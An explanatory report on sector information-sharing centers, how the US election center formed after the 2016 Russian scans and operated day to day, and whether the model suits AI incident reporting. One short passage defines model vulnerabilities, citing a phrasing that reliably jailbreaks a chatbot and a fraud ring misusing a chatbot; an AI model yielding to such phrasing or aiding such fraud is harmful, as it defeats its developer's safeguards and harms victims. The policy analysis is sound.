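# Election security information-sharing centers as a template for AI incident response

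## What is an information-sharing center?

An information-sharing center is a member organization, usually a nonprofit, that collects threat reports from one sector, analyzes them and sends warnings to its members. In the United States, it is formally called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Banks, water utilities, railroads and state governments each have one. Election offices had one from 2018 until 2025, when its federal funding ended and the nonprofit that ran it stopped supporting it. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed one for AI. The technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, replied in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centers already do the job.

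### Where the centers came from

The idea of an information-sharing center dates from May 22, 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63). The directive dealt with critical infrastructure, the physical and computer systems that the economy and the government need for their minimum operations, such as power, banking, water and telecommunications. Automation had linked systems that were once separate, and Clinton expected enemies who could not match the US military to attack these systems instead.

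Clinton ordered the FBI to expand an existing unit into a National Infrastructure Protection Center, a government body that would assess threats, issue warnings and investigate attacks. He also directed officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of infrastructure to set up a private center that would gather reports from companies, analyze them, remove sensitive detail and pass the results to other companies and to the FBI's center.

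The White House let the companies design the private center but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model, because that agency exchanges so much information with people outside the federal government. A center like that would have deep technical expertise and "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions". Clinton preferred voluntary participation and reserved regulation for cases where the market had materially failed. The drafters anticipated some of the obstacles, and in an annex they called for studies of the legal liability companies might face for sharing information, laws that impeded sharing, and ways to protect trade secrets. Congress addressed some of these issues much later, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

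Clinton had asked for a single center, but industry built one for each sector. Financial firms formed the first in October 1999, and telephone companies followed in January 2000. By April 2004 there were 15, which GAO, Congress's auditor, described in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004). The Multi-State center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, opened in January 2003 as a project that New York State ran and paid for. It now belongs to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that also ran the election center. A new directive replaced PDD-63 in December 2003, but federal policy continued to encourage centers without prescribing their design. The National Council of ISACs, through which the centers coordinate, has 28 member organizations, and a center for schools joined in July 2026.

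### Who joins and who pays

Each center draws its members from the sector it serves. The financial center, FS-ISAC, admits banks, insurers, credit unions, payment processors and trade associations, and has members in more than 70 countries. It does not release a member's name without permission.

Big organizations have tended to join before small ones. In 2004 the public transit center covered just under 5 percent of the country's transit agencies, but those agencies carried 60 to 70 percent of the riders. About a third of the roughly 25,000 American financial firms received the financial center's urgent alerts, and those firms held the vast majority of commercial bank assets. GAO took these figures from the industries without checking them.

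These centers have always been funded in different ways. In 2004 the financial center, FS-ISAC, charged members from nothing to $50,000 a year, depending on the level of service they wanted. The truckers' association paid for its center from its own budget, the transit center had started on a $1.2 million federal grant, and the food industry's center had no funding and relied on volunteers. Fees are still common. FS-ISAC sets its fees by a firm's industry and size. The technology center, IT-ISAC, takes no government money and charges dues starting at $3,000 a year.

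MS-ISAC, by contrast, used federal money to offer free membership for most of its history. It had 18,574 members when that money stopped in 2025. Eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive reported, it had 5,618. Many local governments could not afford the new fees. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and Kentucky left after its officials reviewed the state's security programs and decided that membership was not worth the price. A large free membership is therefore rather weak evidence of how much members value the service, and a steep drop in membership does not prove that the service was poor.

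### From a report to a warning

A member of the center notices something wrong and reports it. Staff at the center compare the report with what other members have seen, then send the other members a warning that leaves out the name of the member who reported. Those members then act on the warning, perhaps by blocking an internet address or installing a fix.

Members often submit information anonymously, so even the center's staff do not know who sent it. Bakis and Wang (2017) describe this practice in *Building a National Cyber Information-Sharing Ecosystem*, a guide for the nonprofit research group MITRE, and explain that members get the findings back in a form that protects the source. An alert from the financial center includes a description of the threat, an assessment of its severity, and recommended solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, counts suggested actions as part of "cyber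 threat information."

Much of what passes through a center is tiny. A threat indicator is a technical detail, such as a hostile internet address, that lets others recognize the same attack. Computers can trade indicators by the thousand without anyone reading them, using a common format called STIX and a delivery method called TAXII. People handle the questions that need judgment. In IT-ISAC's *The Value of an Industry Information Sharing Forum*, a brochure from about 2020, one example concerns a member that receives what looks like a ransomware email. The center's staff ask around, find another organization with a similar message, and conclude that it is a hoax. A company looking only at its own inbox would have had a harder time telling. (The brochure is there to attract members, so it is better evidence of how the exchange works than of how often it works.)

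Each step depends on trust, which can fail for different reasons. In 2004 the food industry's center left all analysis to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) because its members worried about privacy. At the Advanced Cyber Security Center, a regional sharing group in Massachusetts, Bakis and Wang found that the more skilled members suspected the less skilled ones would be careless with what they learned. That worry is reasonable, since an attacker who finds out that defenders know an address can move to another.

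### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams address the fear of careless handling by labeling each piece of information to show how far recipients may pass it on. The sender chooses the label, and the standard set of labels is the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) last revised in August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
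|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, for example the people in the room |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organization and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its marking allows has to ask the source. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains how this works inside a center. Suppose a company suffers a break-in and sends the center an account of it marked AMBER. The center's management may pass the account to members, but an ordinary member may not pass it to another member who doesn't already have it. If the company marks the account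 AMBER+STRICT, management must also ask the company before sharing it with any member. A recipient may still use AMBER+STRICT information to protect an outside organization, as long as that organization never sees the document. For example, a security firm could block a hostile address on a customer's network without explaining how it knew about the address.

The labels work only by agreement and are not legally binding. CISA points out that they do not override freedom-of-information laws, so a public office that receives an AMBER warning may have to release it if local law requires it. If the sender of a GREEN warning does not specify a community, recipients may assume it means the whole field of cybersecurity defense, which could be a far larger audience than a company intended.

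### How a center differs from its neighbors

Unlike a regulator, an information-sharing center cannot demand information, order changes or punish a company that refuses. Its members report voluntarily, partly because their reports do not go straight to the government. IT-ISAC works with DHS but does not give it a member's information unless that member agrees. The drawback of this arrangement is that the center has no remedy if a member conceals an embarrassing break-in or ignores a warning.

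An emergency response team helps contain the damage from an attack and get systems running again. The federal example is US-CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team, which was under DHS by 2002 and was responsible for responding to major incidents. The roles of response teams and information-sharing centers overlap. US-CERT took on more preventive work and changed the "Response" in its name to "Readiness", while FS-ISAC now supports its members during an incident as well as warning them before one. But a center can also have no responders, in which case a member under attack has to find help elsewhere.

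Anyone can read a public incident database. Researchers use it to count failures and look for patterns, and a delay of some months does little harm. An information-sharing center sends its warnings to a restricted group. These warnings are most useful in the days before everyone has a fix, when publishing the same details would also help attackers. The two can overlap, since Clinton's directive also envisioned the private center keeping a library of historical data.

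### Three kinds of AI report

People who propose a center for AI can mean different things by a "report", and a center that suits one kind of report may not suit another.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior or failure causes harm or nearly does. For example, a hospital's AI scheduling system pushing urgent patients down the list is an incident, even if a nurse catches the mistake in time.

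A misuse report describes a person or group using an AI system for a harmful purpose, whether or not the system malfunctioned. For instance, a company might discover that a fraud ring has been using its chatbot to write fake bank emails.

A model vulnerability is a flaw in an AI model or its safeguards that others could exploit. One example is a phrasing that reliably gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer trained it to refuse. Such a flaw is worth reporting before anyone has used it.

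One episode can produce all of these. If the fraud ring uses the special phrasing and bank customers lose their savings, the developer has a flaw to repair, the police and other AI companies have a group to look out for, and somebody has a harm to record.

Vulnerabilities in AI models are different from the flaws that models now find in ordinary software, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model finds a mistake in a web server's code that would let an intruder in, it has done the work of a human security researcher. The server's maintainers write a fix, its users install it, and existing channels for software flaws can carry the news. When the flaw is in the model itself, often only the model's developer can repair it, and the repair may be partial. If the developer has published the model for download, copies already on other people's machines stay as they were.

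### What to compare

Whether the kind of center that served election offices could serve AI companies depends on several things, including who holds the information. Pooling reports helps most when each member sees only part of what is happening, so it would help less if a few companies held nearly all the evidence in their own records.

Competition among members can also make sharing harder. IT-ISAC wrote of its own industry that "traditional competitors must become collaborators", which is a lot to ask of companies that sell against each other. County election offices do not have this problem because they do not compete for voters.

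Recipients also need to be able to act on a warning. For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), auditors asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies what hinders the sharing of cyber threat information. Nine of the 21 cited a lack of information they could act on, and ten said information arrived too late. An election office can block a hostile address within minutes of hearing about it, but it is less clear what a school should do if it learns that a chatbot has a weak safeguard, other than wait for the developer to fix it.

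More of the 21 named funding: 13 did, the same number that named limits on sharing classified or sensitive material. Who funds a center determines who can afford to join and what happens to the center when a large funder leaves.

The remaining feature is legal authority. Someone must be able to order a repair, shield a company that admits a failure, or prosecute an attacker. The 1998 design left those powers with the government rather than the center.

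## How did election officials come to share threats after 2016?

In 2016 American election offices had no information-sharing center of their own. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) sent its warnings to state IT departments, which rarely passed them on to the people who ran elections. That summer Russian intelligence officers searched state election systems for weaknesses. Two years later election officials in all 50 states belonged to an information-sharing center for elections. The Department of Homeland Security funded the center, though many of these officials had suspected the department of wanting to take over their work.

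### The warnings of 2016

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) gives the fullest public account of the attacks. On June 23, 2016, attackers got into the Illinois voter registration database through the state's online registration page. They used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form so that the database runs them. They made so few queries at first that nobody noticed for almost three weeks. Staff saw traffic spike on July 12 and took the site and the database offline the next day, but the attackers kept hitting the election board's IP addresses five times a second until August 12. They had gained access to as many as 200,000 voters' records and could have changed or deleted some. The committee knew of no evidence that they did, and it found no sign of altered votes anywhere.

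On August 18 the FBI sent state technical staff a list of suspicious internet addresses from the Illinois attack. The notice carried the AMBER label and did not mention Russia. DHS and MS-ISAC then asked the states to search their own logs for those addresses. The search, together with data from MS-ISAC's network sensors, showed that another 20 states had been targeted. In most of them the Russians had only scanned systems, which Samuel Liles of DHS compared to walking down a street to see who is home.

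The figure of 21 states is therefore mostly a count of states where somebody looked, found a match and reported it. In one state, the state's own report was DHS's only clear sign that the Russians had scanned the secretary of state's website. DHS later concluded that the Russians had probably scanned all 50 states. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had already assumed this by the end of August 2016.

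An IT department could block the addresses on the FBI's list, but it had no reason to think they mattered more than the thousands of others that probe state networks all the time. MS-ISAC sent another alert in October, again without mentioning a foreign government, and very few IT directors told election officials about it. One state sent its logs to MS-ISAC for analysis and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it never heard back.

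Federal officials said so little because they feared spreading panic about the election. Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, told the committee that the administration did not want to "do the Russians' work for them" in that way.

### A year's delay

On June 21, 2017, DHS officials testified in an open Senate hearing that Russia had targeted 21 states. Jeanette Manfra, who then led the department's cybersecurity work, said the owners of the affected systems all knew about it. Many state election officials had heard nothing, so they assumed their states were not among the 21, and some said so in press releases. One state's officials told the committee they had relied on DHS's statement that "if you were one of the 21, you would know."

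DHS telephoned each state's top election official on September 22, 2017. Until then it had notified only the owner of the targeted system, sometimes a private vendor or a local office, according to WGBH's *10 Months After Election Day, Feds Tell States More About Russian Hacking* (2017). Bob Kolasky, a senior DHS official, said the calls contained nothing DHS had not already shared with someone in the state. California's secretary of state, Alex Padilla, disagreed, saying in a statement reported by MeriTalk that DHS had admitted failing to contact California and "two or three" other states. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), whose members include most states' chief election officials, said it was "not clear why DHS waited a year". According to NASS (2017), DHS conceded that it should have told the secretaries sooner.

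I think the least sinister explanation is also the likeliest.

 

DHS and the FBI at first handled the attacks like any hack of a company, where they normally notify the owner of the affected machine. But in elections, the owner of the server and the official who answers to voters are often different people.

### The designation and the resolution against it

Relations were already bad by then. On August 3, 2016, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson had told reporters at a breakfast that he might designate election systems as critical infrastructure. Such a designation gives a sector a lead federal agency, coordinating councils and priority for help. Twelve days later Johnson explained the idea on a call with election officials from all 50 states. Participation would be voluntary, he said, and there would be no regulations. He also said there was no specific or credible threat to the election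 system, although Illinois had shut down its database a month earlier and the FBI had already contacted the state. (Johnson later told the committee he did not think he knew about Illinois at the time.)

The call went badly. Several states said the proposal surprised them and was presented without any particular threat to justify it, and some were unsure whether it would let the federal government run elections. One official mentioned the old line about people from the government being here to help, and added that "it's generally not a good thing."

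Johnson shelved the plan until after the election. In January 2017 he told the secretaries of state that he was close to a decision, heard no new objections, and made the designation on January 6. In the announcement he pointed out that several sectors with the same status, such as dams and water systems, include property owned by states and localities.

The secretaries were not persuaded, and on February 18 NASS adopted a resolution against the designation. NASS cited the states' constitutional authority over elections and complained that Johnson had promised a thorough discussion first, yet members' questions remained unanswered. Kay Stimson, the association's spokeswoman, told eWEEK that some members saw federal encroachment, while others were troubled that nobody had put the terms in writing. Written terms and some experience could later satisfy the second group, but not necessarily the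 first.

Christy McCormick also opposed the designation. She was a commissioner at the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency that helps states run elections. In *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick*, she wrote that the supposed benefits looked no different from help that DHS already offered. The Heritage Foundation's *DHS' Election Power-Grab Raises Huge Questions and Red Flags* includes her warning about councils "run solely by Federal bureaucrats" out of public view.

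The states did not oppose sharing information. On the day of the resolution, the secretaries set up their own cybersecurity task force to help states share information and combat threats. Its duties included building partnerships with federal bodies such as DHS, according to NASS's *States Form Election Cybersecurity Task Force* (2017).

### Georgia's accusation

Georgia was one of two states that declined federal help before the 2016 election. That December, its secretary of state, Brian Kemp, accused DHS of trying to break through the state's firewall. His office listed ten suspicious events, including what Kemp called a "large unblocked scan" on November 15. The DHS inspector general opened an investigation in January (Roth, 2017). A month later, while it was still open, the secretaries' resolution stated as fact that several states had discovered attempted intrusions by DHS.

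The inspector general's staff examined data from both sides, interviewed the contractor behind the November event and repeated the contractor's steps. WABE's *Federal Review Debunks Georgia Election Hack Accusation* reports that the contractor had looked up security guards' weapons licenses in a public database on Kemp's website and copied them into a spreadsheet. In the process, Microsoft programs exchanged automatic messages with the site, HSToday reported, and Georgia mistook this traffic for an attack. The other nine events were also normal use of the website, and none involved pages about elections or voters.

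Kemp accepted that DHS "did not knowingly attempt to breach Georgia's firewall", but still criticized Johnson for ignoring his requests for an investigation. The finding came more than six months after the accusation, long after the secretaries had voted.

### Seats on a council

State officials were wary of working with the federal government because they feared it would take over elections. They also suspected that it would keep what it knew secret, or share it in a form nobody could use. And they feared that news of an attack would embarrass them and shake voters' confidence. Few said so outright, but some states asked the Senate committee to keep their names out of its report, and the committee identified them by number instead.

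The new administration kept the designation, so officials worked to shape it. In July 2017 they met federal staff at MS-ISAC in Albany to draft plans for a coordinating council (EAC, 2017). The council adopted its charter in Atlanta on October 14. Of its 27 voting seats, 24 went to state and local officials, two to the EAC and one to DHS. DHS chaired the executive committee, but state and local officials held three of its five seats.

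The EIS GCC's *Election Infrastructure Subsector Government Coordinating Council Charter* (2017) required members to seek consensus and vote only when that failed. It recognized that members might lack the authority to bind their own governments, and it gave the council no power to order a state to do anything. These terms directly addressed the fear of a takeover and contradicted McCormick's prediction about federal bureaucrats. McCormick joined the council as a nonvoting member. Her complaint about secrecy was better founded, because the charter did not require public meetings.

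In the EAC's *Elections Government Sector Coordinating Council Established, Charter Adopted* (2017), chairman Matthew Masterson said the council let election officials "help shape" what the designation did for them. Masterson was a federal official with a stake in the council's success. States had more mixed views when Senate staff interviewed them in late 2017 and early 2018. Several supported the designation and saw benefits such as the council. Others had seen little benefit relative to the trouble involved, and some still expected a federal takeover.

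### A center of their own

The pilot for an election center began on October 12, 2017, two days before the council's first meeting, and ran until February 9, 2018. DHS's *EIS Communiqué* (2018) lists the participants as Colorado, Indiana, New Jersey, Texas, Utah, Virginia and Washington, plus Travis County in Texas and Weber County in Utah. Seven of the nine had an official on the new council, so some of the people deciding the center's future came from offices that had taken part in the pilot.

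MS-ISAC's analysts were used to writing for security specialists. In weekly calls, the pilot offices told them that election officials needed less technical detail and more explanation of what a threat meant and what to do about it. The analysts also set up a formal process for notifying election officials of an incident, which had been missing in 2016. The pilot put network sensors on election systems too. On February 15 the council voted to make the center permanent, and it opened on March 7.

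By the end of the month 364 organizations had joined, and by the end of the year 1,447 had, including all 50 states. Some of this growth came from easy enrollment rather than trust. Membership was free, and staff had replaced a signed agreement with a checkbox on a web form. EI-ISAC's *2018 Year in Review* (2019) attributes much of the growth to the checkbox. MS-ISAC, which made the same change, grew by more than 150 percent that year.

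The center's director, Ben Spear, gave another explanation in StateScoop's *A new interstate election security body is about to face its first major test*. He said the center had been "somewhat removed from the initial designation" and could act as "a bit of an honest broker". He added that membership was entirely voluntary and that officials seemed comfortable with that.

Connie Lawson, Indiana's secretary of state and the president of NASS, saw less distance between the center and the government. She said in Route Fifty's *State Election Officials Still Angry But Ready to Work With DHS* (2017) that the center "really is DHS as well", so Indiana was accepting the department's help by taking part. Indiana took part anyway, so the nonprofit's independence is a plausible but unproven reason for joining.

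The center may also have eased officials' fear of embarrassment. When StateScoop asked Spear about a suspicious address that Vermont had reported, he declined to discuss any particular state. That discretion probably made problems easier to report, though it is hard to find an official who said so.

### Clearances and briefings

DHS can remove the secret parts of a warning and pass the hostile address to a technician, but somebody in the state has to know why that address matters, and the reason may be classified. DHS therefore set out to get security clearances for up to three officials in each state, and 92 officials had them by August 2018. Others received permission to hear a single secret briefing, an arrangement that an intelligence spokesperson described to CyberScoop as a "one-time limited read-in".

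Intelligence officials gave one of these briefings in February 2018, when the secretaries were in Washington for their winter meeting. New Mexico's Maggie Toulouse Oliver called it "a good start" in the New Mexico Secretary of State's *SOS Toulouse Oliver Takes Lead on Election Security Issues* (2018). WGBH's *Election Chiefs Straddle the Line Between Sounding the Alarm and Being Alarmist* (2018) reports that Arizona's Michele Reagan found some of the information interesting but said it did not change her state's plans. It also reports that some secretaries told David Becker, who runs a nonprofit that works with election officials, that much of the information was not new and that the briefers held back what the secretaries most wanted to know.

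The briefings only partly addressed the complaint about useless secrecy. GAO's *Election Security* (2020) drew on two reviews of DHS's work in 2018, which found that classified briefings did not always include recommendations or come with an unclassified version, so an official could learn of a threat but be unable to explain it to the IT staff who had to stop it.

They seem to have worked better as a sign of good faith. Amy Cohen, who led the state election directors' association, told the Senate that the briefing left questions unanswered but was "incredibly valuable" and showed how seriously DHS took their concerns.

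DHS dealt with the main failure of 2016 through a much simpler change, a list of the IT and election officials to call in each state. One state called the department's progress "quite a turnaround" and said it had been "quick with the mea culpas".

### Help that states could refuse

DHS also offered free security checks to any office that asked. The simplest was a remote scan for known weaknesses, with reports as often as weekly. A more thorough assessment took two weeks, with the second week on site. By October 2018, 35 states and 91 local jurisdictions had signed up for the scans, and DHS had completed in-depth assessments for 21 states and 13 localities.

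States could set their own terms. One addressed the fear of a takeover by adding a clause to its agreement that ended DHS's access to its systems a week after the election. Another state said the visiting team "didn't really understand election systems" on arrival but gave good recommendations. The main complaint was the wait. In late 2017, two states did not expect their on-site checks until after their August 2018 primaries.

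Yet free help had not been enough to win trust before. According to Daniel, all but one state had let DHS scan its systems by Election Day 2016, and three months later the secretaries voted against the designation. Axios' *States making most of "forced marriage" to DHS over election security* (2018) reports remarks by both Kolasky and Lawson. Kolasky thought the relationship improved each time a service helped an official make a decision or do the job. At the same event in March 2018, Lawson said the secretaries had been reluctant "because we didn't understand what it meant" or what DHS could do for them that it could not do already. Lawson had led the opposition, so the remark is good evidence that explanation and experience changed the mind of at least one important official.

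### Exercises and regional staff

In August 2018 officials from 44 states took part in a national exercise with DHS, the National Security Agency and other federal bodies. They worked through scenarios involving false stories on social media, targeted phishing emails, and attacks that knocked election websites offline, sometimes in combination. EAC commissioner Thomas Hicks said one of the most valuable parts was state officials learning how often DHS's warnings come from the intelligence agencies. Knowing this gives officials a reason to take an ordinary-looking alert seriously, even when they can't see the intelligence behind it.

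Hicks also thought the barriers to communication had come down. John Conklin of New York's election board was more restrained, calling the exercise a good complement to the state's own drills. CyberScoop's *Election exercise pairs states with intelligence community in unprecedented opportunity* reported both comments. An exercise also lets an office discover a weakness before voters do, and the Senate committee credited this one with helping officials find serious gaps. The exercise probably also eased the fear of embarrassment, though neither Hicks nor Conklin said so.

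The exercises became annual. The 2019 exercise included 47 states, and the third, in July 2020, had about 2,100 participants from 37 states, according to the EAC's *Federal, State, Local and Private Sector Partners Conduct Nationwide Exercise* (2020).

Officials also got to know the federal employees who worked near them. In 2017, officials in one state complained that their DHS contacts knew nothing about the state and admitted to "just reading the spreadsheet" in front of them. During a statewide election later that year, DHS staff sat with another state's officials all day and passed messages straight to the department's watch center. Officials in a third state found the presence of federal staff "comforting", even though the staff "really didn't do much."

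By November 2019 CISA, which had taken over this work from other parts of DHS, had 24 cybersecurity advisers and 100 physical security advisers around the country. They offered voluntary services to every critical infrastructure sector, not just elections. Having an adviser nearby did not guarantee that officials would learn of threats. One state met with its regional DHS adviser in August 2016 and heard nothing about a foreign threat.

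GAO interviewed election officials in eight states for the 2020 report. Officials in seven said they were very satisfied with CISA's election work, and those in five said the relationship had improved markedly since 2017 and praised the agency's expertise and availability. GAO acknowledged that these views can't be generalized to all 50 states. The officials were also praising CISA as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to its regional staff.

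### What changed their minds

The council, the center, the briefings and the first exercise all came within about a year, so it is hard for anyone copying this model to tell which steps mattered most.

Better communication is the best-documented reason officials came to share threats. State officials complained in 2017 that DHS called the wrong people and did not understand elections, and by early 2018 many of the same officials said it had improved on both counts. Direct testimony also supports the value of the council and the security checks, although some states remained unconvinced. There is much less evidence that officials trusted a nonprofit more than the government, or that they joined because it would protect them from embarrassment, though both claims are reasonable.

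Some of the change was acceptance. In mid-2017 Lawson was still telling the Washington Examiner that "we are against the designation" (*State officials not done fighting federal intrusion into local election systems*). When Route Fifty asked her that October whether she had changed her mind or was just making the best of things, she replied, "it's where we are now". With the designation staying and the 2018 midterms approaching, refusing to cooperate would have gained the states little. Congress also gave them $380 million for election security in March 2018, which may have made them more receptive, though the money did not depend on joining the center.

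Election officials continued to insist that their cooperation be voluntary. When CISA later drafted a rule that would have required election offices to report suspected cyberattacks, NASS leaders asked it to consider making the reports voluntary, Newsday reported. In February 2025 they wrote to the new Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, that the designation they had once opposed had "amplified" their work. They also reminded her that elections "firmly remain a state and local responsibility" and that the states' coordination with DHS was voluntary (NASS, 2025).

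## How did the election center work day to day?

By 2024 the election center worked like a shared security department for offices that could not afford their own. It was built on MS-ISAC, and EI-ISAC reported in its first annual review that the two centers shared an operations center, response team, analysts and engineers at CIS. A county clerk who called about a strange email at 3 a.m. reached the same staff as a town's water department.

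### Members and their committee

Any state, local, tribal or territorial office that ran elections could join. The Center for Internet Security's *EI-ISAC Membership FAQ* listed only one requirement, accepting the terms online. Each office named a "primary member", who decided which colleagues could have accounts. Companies that served a member office could apply to join as supporting members. Election vendors also led their own dues-paying group inside IT-ISAC.

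The exact number of member offices at the election center's peak is hard to determine because federal officials often counted the two centers together. OMB's *State, Local, Tribal and Territorial Security Operations Center*, a program record from the White House budget office, lists 18,763 combined members in March 2023. For the election center alone, CISA set a target of 3,900 members that year, up from 1,447 at the end of 2018.

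Members elected an executive committee to advise the center and vote on matters that working groups or other members raised. The Center for Internet Security's *EI-ISAC Executive Committee* lists 13 committee members for 2023–2024, six of them state officials and seven county officials. They included Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, and a network engineer from a county clerk's office in Missouri. Three of the county officials ran elections in Florida.

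### The agreement with CISA

The committee did not control the money. Federal funds reached CIS through a cooperative agreement, which is like a grant except that the funding agency is substantially involved in the work. CISA's *State, Local, Tribal and Territorial Security Operations Center*, the 2023 notice inviting applications, sets out the terms. CISA offered $43,003,000 for the year starting September 30, 2023, but that sum covered both centers, so it overstates the election center's cost.

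The agreement ran for two years, but CISA would fund the second only if money was available, the work was going well and CISA decided that continuing was in the government's interest. The second year was leaner. According to OMB's record, Congress had ordered funding reductions, and the centers would concentrate on the services in greatest demand. CISA cut $10 million in March 2025. According to Route Fifty's *What's next for cybersecurity, election info sharing?*, a spokesperson said this was less than half of what the agency provided, so the total was more than $20 million a year.

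In the notice, CISA said it would not take a "dominant role" in the work. But it listed 41 tasks, reserved the right to approve one stage before the next began, and could halt an activity immediately if the results fell short of its specifications. CIS had to send the agency daily reports and post at least eight analysts there, all with top secret clearances. With CISA holding this much control and the members limited to giving advice, the center was closer to the arm of DHS that Connie Lawson had described than to Ben Spear's honest broker.

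CISA did not expect CIS to charge membership fees, but it did ask for a plan to maintain some basic service over the long term and sell further services on top. How the centers would operate without full federal support was therefore already under discussion in 2023.

### The operations center and Albert

Analysts staffed the operations center around the clock. They took calls and emails from members, studied suspicious files and watched for alarms from the sensors. When an election office was hacked, a response team could examine its logs and infected machines for free, even if the office had never joined. Security researchers who found a flaw in an office's systems could report it to the center, which checked the report and passed it to the office or vendor that could fix the flaw.

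Most of the alarms came from Albert, a network sensor that the Center for Internet Security (CIS) installs and manages. The CIS *Albert FAQ* explains the process. An office chooses which part of its network to monitor and sends Albert a copy of that traffic. Albert compares the copy with about 25,000 signatures, patterns that known attacks leave in network traffic. If something matches, an analyst at the operations center reviews the alert and decides whether the threat is credible. If it is, the analyst notifies the office, and CIS says this takes less than five minutes on average.

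Albert also logs the addresses at both ends of each connection, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. An analyst who learns of a hostile address today can search these logs to see whether it contacted a member last week. In 2016, the states ran this kind of search themselves. Under the 2023 agreement, CIS had one business day to turn technical details from CISA into new signatures and send them to the sensors.

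Albert has several limits. It can't read encrypted traffic, and it monitors only the part of the network that the office picked. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) offers it only for equipment on an organization's own premises, so it misses whatever an office keeps in the cloud. It also can't block anything, and CIS's *Albert Network Monitoring* compares it to a traffic camera, which can't stop a speeding car.

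Ordering and receiving an Albert sensor normally took three to five weeks, and in 2018 CIS bought them in blocks of 15 to 20 to prepare for the midterms. By that Election Day, 45 states and 84 local jurisdictions had Albert sensors monitoring their voter registration data. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen said about 90 percent of voters would cast a ballot in a jurisdiction or state that Albert monitored. That figure included every voter in a state with a sensor, so it is a poor guide to how many county offices had one.

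By the end of 2018, the election sensors had logged 155 billion records, and analysts had sent members 3,389 notifications that called for action, or about one for every 46 million records. Few county offices could have searched that many records themselves.

### Blocking and endpoint protection

Two other free services could stop an attack as well as report it. The first, Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting, screened the lookup a computer makes to find a web address before it connects to a site. Member offices sent their lookups through the service, which blocked those for known harmful sites. An employee who clicked on a link to one of these sites in a fake email would not reach the page. By March 2023, 5,118 organizations across the two centers had signed up.

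The second was endpoint detection and response, software that runs on individual workstations and servers, looks for suspicious behavior there, and can stop it. It can catch some attacks that Albert misses, because an attack that crosses the network encrypted still has to act on the machine it reaches. By March 2023, the software covered 16,207 devices across both centers, an average of less than one per member.

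### What the federal government could see

Officials who had feared a federal takeover had reason to ask where this data went. State and local governments paid for roughly 80 percent of the Albert sensors, and CIS shared data from those sensors with federal agencies only if the host government agreed. CISA funded the rest and could request all of their alerts and connection logs. Through the blocking service, CIS could see every address an office looked up and kept the list for 30 days, but it could not see what anyone did on a site. The endpoint software had no access to the contents of documents or emails.

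The Center for Internet Security's *Terms and Conditions for Elections Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC) Membership*, revised in December 2023, set RED, the strictest Traffic Light Protocol level, as the default for information that members submitted without a label. A second clause overrode much of that protection by treating a member's silence as consent to share, which IT-ISAC did not do. Unless the member objected in writing, the center could give the information to DHS and other federal partners, and could send it to other members after removing the source's name.

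Members kept some control over their reports after sharing them. An office could retract a report, and the center would delete it and tell everyone who had received it to do the same. If an outsider demanded the information, the center had to alert the office that had shared it and give that office a chance to go to court.

### Weekly and urgent alerts

In 2018 the center sent out 92 written products. These included 52 weekly alerts summarizing the news, 22 plain-language introductions to security terms and ten urgent "cyber alerts", or about one urgent alert every five weeks.

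In an urgent alert before the 2024 election, the Center for Internet Security warned members about emails linking to a survey that asked for their names and home addresses. It published the sender's address, the links and a picture of the email, and told offices to instruct staff not to click or reply. A technician could block the links, and a clerk in an office without a technician could print the picture and pin it up by the desks.

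### The situation room

Around elections, the center opened a virtual situation room where officials described what they were seeing in a group chat. Other offices could say whether they were seeing the same thing, and the center's analysts looked into reports and spotted patterns. Federal staff and some vendors were also present. On Election Day in 2018, analysts wrote a summary of the situation every four hours. They also passed reports, with names removed, between this room and a separate one for 225 federal employees.

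The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* gave members the room's schedule for the 2024 general election: it would open on October 21 for 12 hours a day, switch to 24 hours a day on November 3, and close a day after the polls did. DHS supplied the room's platform, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?*, so the center depended on the government for the room as well as for funding.

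About 1,300 people took part on Election Day and made roughly 50 reports, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024). Most participants were evidently there to listen, which is sensible because when one county reports a hostile address, the others can block it.

The Center for Internet Security's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024) classifies 26 percent of the reports as scanning, much of it routine. Threats against election offices made up 14 percent, up from 2 percent in 2020, mainly because of a wave of emailed bomb threats, none of them credible. There were only about 50 reports, so 14 percent is about seven, and a handful of emails could change these percentages a lot. Members had also used the room to report false claims about voting, which later helped draw the center into a dispute over online speech.

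Some of the center's most useful work was ruling out reported attacks. Before Election Day, a group of hackers claimed to have knocked a member's website offline. CIS asked the member, who said the site had been down for maintenance.

### The envelopes of September 2024

On Monday, September 16, 2024, envelopes containing white powder began arriving at state election offices. Similar letters had arrived the previous November, some of them laced with fentanyl, so nobody could assume these were harmless. Officials evacuated offices in Kansas and Wyoming. Missouri's secretary of state briefly shut off the ventilation in one building.

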